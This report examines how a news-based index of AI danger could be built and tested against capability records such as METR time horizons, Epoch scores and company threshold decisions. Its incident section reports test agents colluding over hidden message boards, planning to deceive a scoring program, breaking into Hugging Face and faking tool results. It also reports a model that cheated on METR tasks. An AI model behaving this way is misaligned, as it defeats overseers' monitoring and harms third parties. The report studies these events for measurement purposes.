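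Coverage also differs by country. Malicious use appeared in 38.6% of Australian articles but 31.1% of American ones. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but 25.1% of Israeli ones. The same AI systems were available in most of these countries, so the differences probably reflect local concerns more than how dangerous AI was in each place.

Such differences distort an index over time only if the mix of outlets changes, and even then the effect may be modest. Right-leaning outlets supplied 5.8% of the American articles. If that share rose to 20% and the figure for malicious use within each group of outlets stayed the same, the overall American figure would rise from 31.1% to about 33%. Access could be a bigger problem. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the 178,172 suitable articles on their list, because the rest had disappeared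 or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. The sample could therefore change if a few large newspapers changed their paywalls.

### Anxiety in headlines

An older index, built by two University of Málaga researchers in *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), measures the tone of headlines about AI. It covers 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries, published from six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to six months after. Each headline's score combines nine features. Some concern how the headline presents AI, such as whether AI is the grammatical subject, whether it performs a human action and whether the headline mentions a threat. Others concern style, such as pronouns, the future tense and easy words. The researchers used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce the nine features to three combined scores, which they then added up.

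After the launch, the number of headlines rose from 273 to 1,409 and the average anxiety score rose by 10.59%. The score fell by 6.82% in the national newspapers and rose by 61.41% in the regional ones.

The regional figure is larger than the increase at any of the four regional newspapers the article discusses individually, where increases ranged from 16% to 59%. The fifth, *Ouest France*, had few headlines. The likely explanation is that each newspaper's share of the regional headlines changed. Before the launch, many came from *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the calmest headlines of the ten newspapers. After the launch, *La Voz de Galicia* roughly doubled its output, while the *Manchester Evening News*, which had the most anxious headlines, published 27 times as many as before. The regional average can therefore rise steeply even if each newspaper's own average changes much less. Baker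 and colleagues avoid this problem in the EPU index by standardising each newspaper separately before averaging.

The nine features also don't fit together well. Their internal reliability, which shows how far they seem to measure one underlying thing, was 0.587, even after the researchers dropped five other features to improve it. The usual minimum is 0.7.

A more basic problem with using the index to judge danger is that it is built on the assumption that the anxiety is mistaken. The researchers define AI anxiety as a response to a distorted picture of AI as independent of the people who build it. A headline about AI escaping human control scores as anxious whether or not the report is accurate. If OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra had produced alarmed headlines, the index would have counted them as anxiety, even though the concern was justified.

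### Counting incidents instead of articles

An incident database lists events in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The best known, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), is the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of AI failures. The public submits reports, and editors check them and group them by event. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), another database, AIAAIC, holds more than 2,200 incidents covered by the media. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses software to scan news from around the world for AI incidents and hazards and to group the articles by event.

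Grouping reports of the same event stops an announcement from counting 50 times because 50 newspapers cover it. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searched 683 million news records, mostly in English and Chinese, and grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. About 30% of the incidents had a single report, while the most heavily covered had 151.

The rule for grouping reports into incidents has to be strict. When Zhang and colleagues counted reports A and C as the same event if both resembled B, more than 260,000 reports merged into one incident. They therefore required every report in a group to match all the others. In a test on 351 known incidents, this stricter rule produced 476 groups, or 36% too many. The excess would do no harm if it were constant, but long-running stories with changing details are probably the most likely to be split into several groups.

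RiskNet has a more thorough human audit than the other news measures of AI risk described here. Three people labelled 2,000 randomly chosen articles about AI, and the language model that picks out risk stories had a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 97.2% against their labels. A keyword filter first selects the articles that the model sees. It found 95.6% of reports already in the two public databases, but it may find a smaller share of incidents that nobody had listed.

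In another random sample of 2,000 AI articles, 70% had nothing to do with risk, 20% discussed risk in general terms and 10% reported a specific event. An index that counted only events would leave out two-thirds of the coverage of AI risk, including most warnings and most of the speculation by columnists. The repository's category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm accounts for 18% of RiskNet's incidents, but the model that assigned these detailed labels had an F1 score of only 0.58. The category also covers autonomous weapons, so a drone strike would count alongside an attempt to make a virus.

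### How reporting effort changes the count

An incident enters a database only if a newspaper reports it and a person or a program then finds the report. Suppose AI causes 1,000 harmful incidents in a year, newspapers report 200 of them and volunteers enter 100. If more volunteers join the next year and enter 160, the database will show a 60% increase even if the numbers of incidents and reports stay the same. A shortage of volunteers could also hide a real increase.

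When collection is automated, the number of reports depends on which sources are chosen rather than on the volunteers' effort. RiskNet's licensed collection of Chinese news starts in October 2023 and supplies 177,000 of the event reports, about two-thirds of the total, so a chart of all the reports by year would jump when that collection begins. Zhang and colleagues also say that such databases have lasting problems with uneven coverage and unclear boundaries between incidents.

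Incidents can also multiply because more people use AI, even if its abilities stay the same. If ten times as many people use the same flawed chatbot, there may be ten times as many incidents. A model that could break into hardened systems, but that a company has not yet released, causes no incidents. For the most severe capabilities, an index of incidents would often rise only after the harm it should have predicted.

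Recording more detail about each incident doesn't fix these problems. In *A unified ontological and explainable framework for decoding AI risks*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) recoded cases from the AI Incident Database, adding details such as who supplied the technology, what kind of harm resulted and how severe it was. Physical harm, for example, has five levels, from negligible to life-threatening. They then used machine learning to look for factors associated with each kind of harm. They note that the database's editors screen cases carefully for authenticity. Screening makes it more likely that a listed incident happened, but it doesn't help identify incidents that are missing. The added details also describe harm that AI has caused rather than harm it could cause.

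### When shares of news become "probabilities"

Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026), in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, calculate probabilities from the OECD's incident news. A small language model, which they chose by comparing three candidates on 100 hand-labelled news items, extracts details such as the type of AI system, the hazard and the people affected. A program then counts how often these occur together. It also assigns each case to one of the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, which depend mainly on what a system is for.

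For facial recognition, the program gives a probability of 0.333 for "unacceptable" risk, 0.167 for "high", 0.167 for "limited" and 0.333 for "minimal". Fumagalli and colleagues explain that these figures show how the risk levels are distributed across the news items in the dataset. They do not mean that a facial recognition system has a one-in-three chance of causing unacceptable harm. Estimating that chance would require knowing how many such systems are in use, including those that never make the news.

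Six news items split two, one, one and two would also give these four figures. The dataset may contain more than six items on the subject, but if there are only six, reclassifying one would change the result. Under one rule, the program issues a warning when the share for "unacceptable" is at least 0.3. Moving one of the two "unacceptable" items to another level would cut that share to 0.167 and cancel the warning.

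Fumagalli and colleagues present their program as a demonstration and list unreliable or unrepresentative news as a weakness. They also want non-experts to use such tools, and non-experts are the most likely to take a number labelled "probability" literally. If 40% of the articles in an AI-danger index mentioned a dangerous capability, and the index reported this as a 40% "probability" of one, readers could easily make the same mistake.

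### Share prices as a rival to text

Economists have also measured AI shocks without news text, using the daily share prices of large American companies that are important to AI. They estimate how much each share would normally move on a given day, then look for days when many of the shares move much more than that. They remove shocks that hit every industry, such as the start of the pandemic.

The direction of the moves doesn't matter. Suppose five AI shares each normally move by 2% a day, and one day they change by +5%, −4%, +6%, −5% and +4%. Their average change is 1.2%, but every share has moved at least twice as much as usual. Dividing each move by 2% and squaring the result gives an average of 5.9, compared with about 1 on a normal day.

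This method has advantages over counting articles. It needs no word list, so new vocabulary doesn't affect it, and prices respond within minutes. Investors also have a reason to check stories, because they lose money if they react to a false one. However, the method mainly picks out days with acquisitions, product launches, new versions of existing products, and regulation, all of which change the expected profits of AI companies. A new model that customers will love may move prices as much as one that could help attackers.

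The method also depends on which companies have publicly traded shares. OpenAI and Anthropic had none up to the end of 2024, so news about their models could affect the measure only through companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, which have many other sources of profit. Investors, like reporters, usually can't see test results that a company keeps private.

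## Records of AI capability that an index could be checked against

Share prices and incident counts are only indirect measures of what AI systems can do. Other researchers measure the systems directly, and their results could serve as ground truth for an AI-danger index. The longest of these records are only loosely related to danger, and the most relevant ones have very few entries.

### How long a task an AI system can finish

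METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, maintains the best-known record. For each AI model it estimates a time horizon: the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on the same task and fits a curve:

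log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person takes in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α ÷ β. With α = 6 and β = 1, for example, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the model would complete 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute ones. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

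| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one working week |

The GPT-5 figure comes from METR, the GPT-4 figure from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), and the Claude figures from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for Astra and reports that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

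The series covers models from 2019 onward, and METR has published the chart since March 2025. METR added models on 15 dates between then and 8 May 2026, about once a month. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models. The chart got no new points between 8 May and November, so anyone checking an AI-danger index against it in early autumn would have found no result for Astra.

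By then, METR had nearly run out of hard tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June 2026, METR could not produce a usable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

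As models complete more of the test tasks, the analysts' choices also matter more. METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, so it uses an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

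The chart is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how good a given model is. But equal rates on the chart can reflect different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A tenfold increase in task length is much easier from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so it would count against an AI-danger index if it rose equally during both.

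AI systems also do worse on real work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from inside two companies, both at an 80% success rate. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI saw in its own research work, and 41 times as long as those Google saw. The comparison is inexact because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures and the companies' tasks may include some that nobody could complete, but a ratio of 33 is too large to dismiss. Much real work, unlike METR's tasks, is not self-contained and has no answer that a program can check.

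### Combining many tests into one score

A single test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 and had reached 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026. Further improvements in models can barely raise that score.

Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, deals with this problem by combining many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that each model has one underlying level of ability, and that each test has a difficulty and a slope:

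expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch estimates all these values together, which is possible because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 130, a new one has a difficulty of 155, and both have a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 150 would score 98% on the old test and 27% on the new one. A model with an ability of 155 would score 99% and 50%. Only the new test clearly distinguishes the two models, so the combined index can keep rising as long as somebody keeps writing harder tests.

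The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and when it launched the index, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. No score marks the point at which a model gains a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into a bank. Past scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch adds models or tests, so a fair check of a news index would use the scores as first published. Some scores come from the companies, which may report only flattering ones. Epoch limits this bias by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, but it can't fully correct for models that companies have tuned to do well on popular tests.

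The index also mostly covers subjects that are easy to test. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability sped up from 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. That caveat matters for biology, where checking an answer can take weeks in a laboratory.

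### Tests of particular dangers

Governments and AI companies also run tests aimed at specific harms. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from around 10% in early 2024. The length of cyber tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every eight months. Companies publish cyber scores when they release models, but they often change tests, as OpenAI did for Astra.

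Epoch also calculates a separate cyber index, which includes many cyber tests that are not in its general index. It is probably the closest available record to a regular series on a single dangerous capability. However, it combines scores on exercises and can include only models that somebody has been able to test.

Quizzes are less useful for biological weapons, because what matters is what a person could do with the model's help. A controlled trial can test this by randomly assigning people to use either the AI system or only the internet, then giving everyone the same task. In a small trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it.

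That summer, the research group Active Site ran a larger trial in a laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted the kinds of practical work needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference of one person. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so a modest benefit is still possible. The two trials used models of about the same age, and their results probably differ mostly because writing a plan is different from carrying it out.

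Both trials are also out of date, since they came long before Claude Mythos 5.1, the model Anthropic placed at CB-1. If a trial takes two months to run and longer to analyse, the next model may be released before the results are available.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a quicker design for research work. In a pilot, people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Researchers could repeat the exercise with each new model to produce a series of hours saved. The speed-up doesn't measure danger, since the task was harmless and the participants weren't novices. But a version with novices and a safe laboratory task would be a useful check on an AI-danger index.

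A model can get a perfect score on a dangerous-capability test without posing a real-world danger. Many of the practice systems that models attack in these tests have no defenders watching them, and testers often use a version of the model without the public version's refusals. A real attacker also needs access and a motive. A cyberattack requires a target with unpatched flaws, and a biological weapon requires materials and laboratory skill.

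The number of software flaws that people report to public databases is one possible record of AI's effects outside testing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in these reports after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, and treats it as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. The reports arrive continually and go back decades. However, their number also rises when more people look for flaws or when companies pay more for them, and it mostly reflects defenders' work, since criminals do not report the flaws they intend to use.

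### When companies declare that a threshold has been crossed

Several AI companies have defined capability levels at which they will add protections, and they announce when a model reaches one. The table lists some of these announcements.

| Date | Company | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | could not rule out the level at which a model significantly helps people with basic training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons |
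| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | treated as "High" in biology, as a precaution |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | reached an early-warning level for help with such weapons |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | treated as "High" in cybersecurity |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra | could not rule out "Critical" in cybersecurity |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra | met "Critical" in cybersecurity |
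| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | met CB-1 for chemical and biological weapons, but fell short of CB-2 |
| Early November 2026 | Anthropic | none named | "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI progress |

These dates are the most relevant record for judging how close a dangerous capability is, because they mark when an informed party judged that it had arrived. But each company sets its own thresholds and tests, and can change both. Google DeepMind's early-warning level is deliberately lower than the level it is meant to warn about, so counting it alongside OpenAI's Critical decision would be a mistake. Several entries show only that the company could not prove a model safe. If companies became more cautious, there would be more such entries even if models had stopped improving.

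The date to check an index against can be ambiguous. For Astra, the finding of "could not rule out" came 25 days before the finding of "met", and the model had its abilities before either. An index that peaked between the two, in mid-August, would be late by the first date and early by the second.

The last entry shows how much judgment these decisions involve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in Anthropic's policy. Overall capabilities must be progressing, or be expected to progress, at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in METR's investigation of Anthropic, argues that the company has already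 crossed it.

METR's investigators estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold lies well inside that interval, so the evidence cannot establish the date of the crossing. Outsiders also can't examine much of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

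### An incident that outsiders investigated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. News-derived databases would list this as one incident with many reports. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a better check on an index, because its investigators read the agents' own records.

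The agents were taking a capture-the-flag test called ExploitGym, in which each had to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve its flag. Mistakes in the test made some of the tasks impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

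According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. But they wrongly believed that another program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. Hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive that program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

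METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. Ordinary test scores would not show this because tests such as ExploitGym score one agent at a time. A test can therefore understate danger as well as exaggerate it, especially if the danger comes from many copies of a model working together.

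The investigation also changed what newspapers could report about the agents' motive. In July, The Decoder relayed OpenAI's report that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. A month later, METR concluded that the agents seemed more interested in how the scorer worked. News also lagged behind events, as OpenAI disclosed only later that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

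OpenAI did not pay METR for the investigation, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. Three investigators spent a total of six days at the company. OpenAI set the period they could examine, agreed on seven questions with them, and could redact non-public information. METR states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators also admit that they considered how their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of the wording.

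The investigators had unusually rich evidence in about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had faked tool results.

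A single investigation can confirm or correct an index's reading for one month, but it cannot provide a series of measurements over time. METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the most serious. The Decoder notes that METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies. If companies kept comparable logs, researchers could adjust for the growing use of AI by counting incidents per million hours of agent activity. They could not calculate this rate from news archives, which don't record those hours.

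### Forecasters and prediction markets

Expert forecasts and prediction markets are a poor standard for checking an index, even though they are numerical, because they are opinions about what the record of AI capability will show and can be wrong in the same way as the news.

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. November's estimate of about a working week is near the top of her range.

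Other researchers' median forecast was that by 2028 a model could handle tasks longer than 7 minutes without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, more than a year ahead of that date. The estimate is uncertain because Astra gets nearly everything in the test right.

Prediction markets update faster. In Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders bet play money on an outcome that Epoch will publish. In April 2026, the market price implied a 54% chance of a top score between 170 and 180. The question will have a clear answer at the end of the year, and a researcher could compare the market's daily movements with those of a news index. But traders read the news, so an exaggerated article could raise both the market price and the index, and their agreement would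 then not be evidence that the index is accurate.

Forecasts are more useful as a baseline for an index than as a record to check it against. Someone proposing an AI-danger index could test whether it predicts the next Epoch score or threshold decision better than forecasters already do. If it doesn't, it is simpler to read the forecasts.

### How the records compare

| Record | Independence from news | New readings | Past data | Relevance to danger |
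|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | high | roughly monthly until May 2026, then a six-month gap | 26 models in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis | indirect, mostly software |
| Epoch index | high | as models and tests appear | models with at least four test scores | indirect; closer for the cyber version |
| Cyber tests | high, but companies choose what to publish | irregular | many scores on changing tests | fairly direct |
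| Trials with novices | high | rare | a handful | direct for biology |
| Threshold decisions | fairly high | several a year | few, with different definitions | direct |
| Investigated incidents | fairly high | rare | one detailed case | direct, on real systems |
| Forecasts and markets | low | up to daily | short | depends on the question |

The danger-specific tests are the best match for the distance between today's best model and a stated level, provided the test includes what that level refers to. Threshold decisions help by showing what score a company considered high enough.

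An index of the time remaining should predict the dates of those decisions, and METR's trend can be used for a rough extrapolation. Suppose a dangerous task would take a human expert four working weeks and today's horizon is one week. Reaching it requires two doublings, or about seven months at 3.6 months each. If the estimated horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by more than four months in either direction. This calculation also assumes that the danger arrives when a model can do such a task half the time, which nobody has established.

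None of the records measures the probability of harm. Investigated incidents come closest because they show what a system did without being told to, and sometimes how many systems could have done it. For example, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and about 1,200 of them joined the message board. But those agents were in a test with broken tasks, so the proportion can't be applied to AI systems in ordinary use.

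### If people can measure capability, why count articles?

A direct record of AI capability exists, though it is patchy, so a news index has to add information beyond METR's chart. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) is a news story about that chart and describes the excitement and unease that each update provokes. When METR publishes a high number, newspapers write about it, and an AI-danger index would rise. The two series would agree, but the index would only be repeating METR's number with added noise.

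News can be faster than evaluations. METR needs a week or two for an evaluation, and its chart had no new points in the months when Astra appeared, while newspapers could cover OpenAI's announcement within hours. But anyone could read the announcement itself just as quickly, and it also explained what OpenAI had tested, so counting the articles about it adds no information.

News is faster than the companies only when a reporter learns something the companies have not published. Such a leak could be extremely valuable, but it would first appear in one or two articles. An index would hardly move until other newspapers repeated the story, and anyone who had read the original would already know by then.

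Daily readings add little, because the capability of the best available model is roughly constant except when a company finishes training a new one or somebody finds a better way to use an old one. If two releases are 60 days apart, a daily index gives 60 readings of a quantity that has changed once, and its other movements reflect whatever reporters were interested in. Daily data would be more useful for measuring the probability of harm, which can change overnight if a company opens a model to the public or a software maker fixes a serious flaw. But an index would have to distinguish those stories, which most counts of worried articles don't do.

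Some countries and companies publish no tests, but outsiders can run their own on any models they release. METR, for example, has measured several Chinese models, including ones from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Test results are missing mainly for systems that nobody outside can use, such as a company's unreleased model or a military programme.

News can help uncover secret AI weapons programmes, though probably not as an index. A government that hides such a programme is also likely to keep it out of the newspapers, so greater secrecy would lower the share of coverage. A low reading could mean that the country has no such system or that its reporters can't write about one. Individual articles are more useful, since investigators could use a report of unusual chip purchases or a sudden ban on researchers' travel to decide where to look.

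The last answer, public perception, is the most convincing, because no test of an AI model can show how worried people are. Surveys measure worry more directly, but few repeat the same question every week, and no survey run now can measure what people thought in 2019. A news index could fill some of that gap, although it would measure what editors print and only indirectly what readers believe.

Used this way, the news index would be most interesting where it disagreed with the direct record of capability. If scores on the cyber index rose by 10 points in a quarter while news coverage of AI hacking stayed flat, the public might be missing something important. If coverage tripled while the scores barely moved, people might be reacting to a film or an election, or models might already be scoring near the maximum on the tests. A researcher would need a separate record of capability to notice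 the disagreement, and would have to read the articles and examine the tests to explain it.

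## How an AI-danger index could be tested and what could defeat the test

A researcher who has a separate record of capability test results can use forecasting to test an AI-danger index. If the index contains any information about how close a dangerous capability is, forecasts of the next test results should be more accurate when they use both the index and past results than when they use past results alone.

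### Fixing the rules in advance

The researcher first writes down a target, such as the highest score on Epoch AI's cyber index at the end of the next quarter, as first published. This score measures distance for one capability. "How close AI is to being dangerous" wouldn't work as a target because it mixes a date, a distance and a probability.

She also defines the events the index should anticipate, such as a company's first announcement that a model meets its threshold for major cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under that rule, OpenAI's two announcements about Astra are one event, dated 1 September 2026, and she can't switch to the August date if it turns out to fit the index better.

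Next she fixes the newspapers, the definition of a relevant article, and the scoring rule, including the exact prompt and language model. She should choose a model with downloadable weights and keep her own copy, because a company may withdraw a commercial model halfway through the test. If she has to switch models, Carlson and Dell's correction helps, because estimates corrected with human labels should differ between models only in their precision.

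The correction needs a validation sample. Dell and Rambachan say that a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question if the classifier is reasonably accurate. They give a formula by Broska, Howes and Van Loon for how many labels the combined data are worth:

effective labels = n × N ÷ (n + (N − n) × (1 − ρ²))

Here n is the number of articles that people label, N is the total number of articles, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's answers and the correct ones. With 200 labels, 10,000 articles and a ρ of 0.9, the estimate is as precise as one from about 970 labels without the classifier. With a ρ of 0.5, it is only as precise as one from 265 labels, so the classifier hardly helps.

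Then she freezes the index and waits. Testing it on old news would be quicker, but a language model's training data may already include what happened next. Researchers have two partial remedies. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve language models, each on text that stops at the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. A model with a 2018 cutoff could score articles from 2019 without hindsight. But each model has only 1.3 billion parameters, so it may score some articles less accurately than a larger model would.

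The other remedy is to measure how much the model has memorized. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test in which a model is asked whether a company's shares rose or fell around a given date, without being shown any news from the time. A higher probability on "up" or "down" suggests that the model has memorized more. For Llama-3.3-70B, whose training text ended in December 2023, this measure dropped sharply for dates in the following year. A researcher could similarly ask her scoring model, without showing it an article, whether any company had announced a Critical cyber model by September 2026. If it can answer correctly, its scores for earlier articles are suspect.

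### Two forecasting equations

Let Cₜ be the best cyber score published by the end of quarter t, and Nₜ the news index for that quarter. One equation forecasts the next change in the score from the last change, and the other also uses the change in the index:

- Without the index: Cₜ₊₁ − Cₜ = a + b(Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁) + error
- With the index: Cₜ₊₁ − Cₜ = a + b(Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁) + d(Nₜ − Nₜ₋₁) + error

The researcher estimates a, b and d separately for each equation from earlier quarters, makes both forecasts, and waits for the result. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5 in both equations, and the score rose by 4 points last quarter. The equation without the index predicts a rise of 3 points. If d is 0.2 and the index rose by 10, the equation with the index predicts a rise of 5 points. If the score then rises by 6 points, the error is 3 points without the index and 1 point with it.

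Over three years, she would have 12 such comparisons. The index fails if its equation has the larger average squared error. A slightly smaller error isn't enough to pass, because it could be due to luck. If the two equations were equally good, the one with the index would still have a 19% chance of being closer in at least 8 of the 12 quarters, but only a 2% chance of being closer in at least 10. She could therefore require the equation with the index to be closer in at least 10 quarters.

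A researcher testing the index should also run the test with a plain count of all articles about AI in place of the index. If that count forecasts just as well, scoring articles for danger does not improve the forecast.

Random error in the index makes d look smaller than it is. If such error accounts for half of the variation in the index's changes, the estimate of d will be about half its true value. Carlson and Dell show how to adjust for this. The adjustment makes sense for testing whether coverage and capability are related, but less sense for a forecasting test, because users of the index will have only the noisy version.

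### Two rising lines

The equations use changes because AI coverage and AI capability have both been rising, as Shen's *Wall Street Journal* data and METR's time horizons show. Any two series that rise steadily will be highly correlated, even if they are unrelated. The invented figures below show how misleading such a correlation can be.

| Quarter | Capability score | Change | Danger articles per 1,000 | Change |
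|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 10 | |
| 2 | 102 | +2 | 11 | +1 |
| 3 | 106 | +4 | 12 | +1 |
| 4 | 108 | +2 | 15 | +3 |
| 5 | 112 | +4 | 18 | +3 |
| 6 | 114 | +2 | 19 | +1 |
| 7 | 118 | +4 | 20 | +1 |
| 8 | 120 | +2 | 23 | +3 |
| 9 | 124 | +4 | 26 | +3 |

The levels of coverage and capability have a correlation of 0.99, but their quarterly changes have a correlation of exactly zero. Coverage grows as much in quarters when capability rises by 2 points as in quarters when it rises by 4. Coverage also gives no useful warning, since its changes have a correlation of only 0.17 with the next quarter's changes in capability, based on seven pairs.

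A correlation of 0.99 between levels is no reason to trust an index, but correlating changes instead can miss a real relationship. Every test score contains some error, and subtracting one score from another combines the errors of both. Subtracting also removes the upward trend, which was most of the movement, and the remaining noise could easily hide a real but weak relationship. A correlation near zero between changes therefore does not prove that an index is useless.

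### Six events in three years

Threshold announcements suit the question better than scores do, but there are few of them. Suppose a 36-month test contains 6 events, each in a different month. The index raises an alarm for 9 of those months, using only articles published before each month began, and catches 3 of the 6 events.

That sounds respectable until we work out what random alarms would do. They would cover a quarter of the months (9 ÷ 36), so on average they would catch a quarter of the events, or 1.5. The chance of catching exactly k events is

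C(9, k) × C(27, 6 − k) ÷ C(36, 6)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up these chances gives the following results.

| Events caught | Chance that random alarms would do at least as well |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47.5% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

Catching 3 events is twice the average for random alarms, but about one in seven indices that raised alarms at random would catch at least that many. To pass the usual 5% significance test, the index would have to catch at least 4.

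Such a strict standard will reject many useful indices. Suppose each event has a 50% chance of falling in one of an index's alarm months, double the random rate. The index would have only a 34% chance of catching the 4 or more events out of 6 that it needs to pass.

Trying several versions of the index creates the opposite problem, because a useless version can look good by chance. If someone tests ten unrelated useless versions, the chance that at least one catches 4 events is about 22%. This is the main reason to freeze the index before testing it.

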